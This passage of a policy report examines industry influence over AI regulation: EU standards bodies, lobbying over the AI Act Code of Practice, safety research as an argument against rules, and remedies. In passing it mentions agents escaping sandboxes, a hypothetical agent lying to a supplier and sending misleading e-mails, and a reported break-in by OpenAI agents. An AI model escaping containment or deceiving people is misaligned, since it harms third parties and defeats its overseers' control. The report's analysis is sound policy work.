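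The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, decided the case on 25 November 2026. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) reports that she found no maladministration. The Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, and it reviews the substance of standards before approving them. She still suggested ways the Commission could encourage more openness. The inquiry examined the Commission's conduct, so the decision does not settle whether companies dominate JTC 21.

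The law on access to standards documents is also unsettled. The EU's Court of Justice has ruled that the public interest requires disclosure of approved standards. But the court took no position on minutes or lists of participants, according to a letter published in the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026).

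### Did companies weaken the Code of Practice?

The Code of Practice for general-purpose models began more openly. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting from September 2024, and about 1,000 participants could comment. But the Act gives developers a leading role, with everyone else in support. Developers also attended dedicated workshops with the chairs, without the other participants.

In April 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, a German campaign group, concluded from interviews and lobbying papers that technology companies "enjoyed structural advantages" and had weakened the rules (Euronews, 2025). The two groups also alleged that the consultancies the Commission had hired to support the drafting had conflicts of interest, according to *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025).

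In *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) made the more specific accusation that a few leading American companies had received private meetings with the Commission and exclusive access to the latest text as drafting neared its end. Their article is an opinion piece and gives no details of the meetings. Still, Nemitz is a former Commission director, and a speaker in Tech Policy Press' *How the EU's Voluntary AI Code Is Testing Industry and Regulators Alike* also describes private meetings in which the Commission proposed a grace period to developers.

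Nemitz and Oueslati blame the way EU officials measured success. If the Code counts as a success only when large companies sign it, each company can threaten not to sign unless the text is weakened. Meta announced in February 2025 that it would not sign, months before the final version came out.

The most important known change concerned people's rights. Birhane, Angius and colleagues write in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026) that successive drafts weakened the Code until protections for human rights became optional. In March 2025 a group of European lawmakers, including Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, protested in a letter to the Commission. They feared that developers who "adopt more extreme political positions" could distort European elections, according to Fortune (2025).

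The final Code always requires developers to assess four risks, which include cyberattacks and loss of control but not discrimination. It therefore clearly covers an agent that breaks out of its sandbox, but leaves one that unfairly rejects job applicants mostly to other rules. It is debatable whether leaving out discrimination harmed the public. A code about large-scale dangers may reasonably concentrate on them, but the high-risk rules for hiring agents will not apply until December 2027.

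Industry asked for a weaker text. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* reports that Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach" in a confidential paper. But the US government also wrote to the Commission to oppose the Code, and Benifei told Fortune that the political climate might have contributed to the changes. The Commission itself wanted to look friendly to innovation. These pressures reinforced one another, and the evidence does not show how much each contributed.

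The companies did not get everything they wanted. CCIA Europe, a technology trade association, complained in *AI Act* (2025) that the final Code "still imposes a disproportionate burden". A trade association would probably complain about any costly rule, so this is weak evidence that the Code is strict. The testing requirements that Gardhouse and colleagues praise are better evidence. Companies had better access than other participants, and the text on rights changed in their favour, but the evidence does not fully establish that their access caused the change.

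### Safety research as an argument against rules

Companies can also influence regulation through research meant to make AI safe. Wu distinguished between avoiding a law and changing it, and he thought of changing it mainly as lobbying. Yew and Judge argue that technical work can also change the law, by directing regulators towards voluntary standards that industry controls.

Their main example is the testing of AI models. In 2023 OpenAI suggested that governments should focus on developing "nascent" methods for evaluating risks and capabilities. The next year Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in response to California's proposed SB 1047 that the immaturity of evaluation "is a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". Companies also offer "if-then" commitments, promising to add certain safeguards if a model shows a certain dangerous ability. When a company chooses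 the ability, the test and the safeguards, it effectively writes its own rule and gains a reputation as the technical authority.

For example, a developer might offer regulators a benchmark on which its purchasing agent resists 99 per cent of hostile e-mails. If regulators adopt the score as their measure of safety, the developer has a reason to improve it. But the benchmark does not count the misleading e-mails the agent sends or the requests it makes that slow down other people's websites. Regulators would have a precise measure of the risk that customers already pay to reduce, but no measure of the risks to third parties.

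Yew and Judge raise a similar concern about alignment techniques. Companies present these techniques as automatic, which hides the human labour behind them and makes it harder to decide who is liable for what an agent does. If an agent lies to a supplier, its developer can call the lie an unexpected result of training, even though people chose the examples and decided which answers to reward.

The argument that safety tests are too immature to be required by law has some basis, since AISI acknowledges that researchers poorly understand how well many monitoring techniques work. But if tests are too unreliable to support a legal requirement, companies can't rely on them to show that no requirement is necessary. Immaturity is a good reason not to write one particular test into a statute, but it doesn't justify letting the developer be the only one that examines the agent.

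Yew and Judge identify a way capture could happen. To show that it did happen, we would need to find a specific rule that lawmakers weakened because of this research, when a stronger one would have served the public better.

### How much capture is there?

Nobody has a reliable measure of industry's influence over AI rules. Wei and colleagues (2024) interviewed policy experts, who described channels of influence such as setting the agenda, shaping academic research and managing the information that officials receive. Interviews can uncover private influence that the press never reports, but they depend on what people know and are willing to admit.

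Birhane and colleagues used news reports instead. Seven experts met weekly for more than ten months to discuss reports on AI regulation. From these meetings and earlier research on industries such as tobacco, oil and pharmaceuticals, the team listed 27 mechanisms of capture in five categories. They include lobbying, political donations, jobs for former officials, sponsorship of research and disregard for existing laws. The team then looked for these mechanisms in 100 articles, of which 25 came from a collection that researchers had shared among themselves and 75 were Reuters stories from around the time of three international AI summits. Two researchers read each article, and the team recorded 249 instances in total.

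This does not mean there were 249 captured rules. Birhane and colleagues state that their study "does not seek to quantify the extent to which capture occurs". The results also depended heavily on which articles they read. Lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of the articles from the researchers' collection but in only 3 per cent of the Reuters stories. Before the two readers discussed their answers, they had chosen exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and had none in common for 35. Settling these disagreements together was a reasonable way to produce a final list, but the disagreements show how much judgment the list required.

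Some of the mechanisms would also not meet the test for capture. The list counts a company that breaches copyright under "disregard existing laws", but breaking a rule doesn't change it. The list is most useful to someone investigating a particular decision, who could check whether it involved donations, private meetings or officials who own shares in the companies they regulate.

Tran and colleagues studied one channel in more detail, the public comments that US federal agencies generally have to invite before they issue a rule. Critics fear that companies will use the comment process to overwhelm officials with technical material, a problem known as information capture. Tran and colleagues collected 2,664 substantial comments from 40 AI-related consultations and used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited.

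Researchers found that businesses supplied less evidence than most other organisations. In comments of equal length, universities cited 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did, and civil society organisations 2.3 times as many. Trade associations, which often speak for businesses, cited 1.7 times as many. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did.

Tran and colleagues conclude that comments alone give little support to the theory of information capture. However, they counted what people sent to officials and did not measure how officials used it. A developer's account of how its own agent failed might cite no sources and still be the most useful evidence officials receive. Earlier studies of other industries found that businesses had disproportionate influence on final rules. Companies can also reach officials through lobbying, the press and testimony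 to Congress.

### When strict rules favour large companies

Companies can also benefit from strict rules. Suppose compliance costs €400,000. That is 4 per cent of annual revenue for a company that takes in €10 million, but only 0.004 per cent for one that takes in €10 billion. The larger company might welcome the rule if it drives smaller competitors out of the market.

Dickinson's main example is the California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018. A wealthy property developer had funded a ballot initiative for stronger privacy rights, and legislators hurried to pass their own law before the public could vote. Lobbyists and industry insiders supplied some of the law's language, which softened its requirements. An official assessment found that small firms would probably bear a disproportionate share of the compliance costs. Later, large technology companies commented on the detailed rules, paid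 for policy papers and hired former officials.

Dickinson concludes that the choice is between the status quo and "whatever Google might wish the law to be". This goes further than the example supports, because Dickinson also accepts that the law meaningfully expanded people's rights and prompted other places to consider similar laws. A law can be partly captured by industry and still leave the public better off than no law would.

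A company's support for a law, or opposition to it, is not enough to show capture. Critics can accuse a large developer of wanting to escape regulation if it opposes a licensing law, or of wanting to exclude competitors if it supports the law. Both accusations are sometimes right, but testing them requires looking at what the law would do, including how much harm it would prevent and what it would cost companies of different sizes.

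The risk of capture is a good argument against some kinds of regulation, especially detailed requirements modelled on one company's product. Dickinson warns that dominant companies often promote their own internal practices as "best practices", knowing that competitors with different designs will struggle to copy them. A rule that requires a payment system to enforce a spending limit, but lets companies decide how to build it, is harder to use against competitors. Lawmakers can also place lighter duties on small companies, although a small company can still release a dangerous agent. California's SB 53, for example, requires only large frontier developers to publish a safety framework.

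The risk of industry capture can also be an argument for regulation. Under the White House commitments, AI companies choose and pay their own safety auditors, so leaving that arrangement in place would not protect the public from industry influence.

### Remedies and their evidence

The easiest remedy is for standards bodies to publish their members' names and employers, along with consultants' clients. JTC 21's own platform shows only which national body appointed each expert. Some national bodies already publish their members, and their example suggests that publication alone does not produce balance. By Corporate Europe Observatory's count, industry holds more than half the places on France's AI committee and civil society 4 per cent. On the British committee, two of 89 members come from civil society. But a published list would at least let others notice when seven apparently independent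 experts work for the same company.

Another remedy is to pay people to represent the public. The EU already gives organisations for consumers, environmental interests and workers a total of about €2.6 million a year for all their standards work, not just AI. The consumer organisation has experts in every JTC 21 working group, and a separately funded organisation for small businesses leads the group responsible for risk management. Civil society members told Corporate Europe Observatory that they were improving protections for fundamental rights, although this is their own assessment. The funded organisations cannot vote on the final standards. More money would let them attend more meetings, but companies would have a stronger reason to compromise with them if they could vote.

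The evidence is better for employing technical staff in government. The Commission previously relied on the consultancy Ernst & Young to assess draft standards, but that firm works for technology companies and has staff on JTC 21. For AI, the Commission decided to use its own experts. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with their detail, structure and scope. The Commission's rejection of ISO/IEC 42001 is the clearest case of public officials stopping an unsuitable standard before it gained legal force.

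Such staff are scarce, as the AI Office's hiring difficulties show, and public appointments can create conflicts of their own. Four civil society organisations have complained about the Commission's choice of a special envoy for industrial AI, according to the European Ombudsman's *The European Commission's compliance with the EU Staff Regulations* (2026). Officials also need an alternative to a bad standard, because they will be under pressure to accept it if rejecting it would leave companies with no guidance. The AI Act lets the Commission write its own "common specifications" in some circumstances, though in February 2026 it had no plans to do so. Nemitz and Oueslati point out that the Commission could also give the Code general validity without the companies' signatures, which would make a threat not to sign much less effective.

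Independent testing would make regulators less dependent on companies' own results. There is little direct evidence that it prevents capture, but METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in corrected OpenAI's first account of the agents' motives. However, OpenAI had a say in what METR could examine and publish. A tester would be more independent if a regulator chose it, decided what it should examine and billed the company.

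Courts provide a second route because they need not accept an industry's view of what is safe enough. In *The T.J. Hooper*, the tug owner had followed common practice and still lost. Europe's courts have also made standard-setting more accountable. In 2016 the Court of Justice held that harmonised standards are part of EU law, and in 2024 it required their disclosure, citing the public's right to know the law. Corporate Europe Observatory used both rulings in its complaint.

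Companies can influence this route too, by hiring good lawyers and asking legislators to limit their liability. A weak standard may also help them in court, if a judge accepts that following it amounted to reasonable care. Lawmakers could reduce that danger by treating compliance with a standard as evidence of care but not as a complete defence. A company that knew its agent was harming strangers could then be liable even if it had fully met a standard its own engineers helped write.
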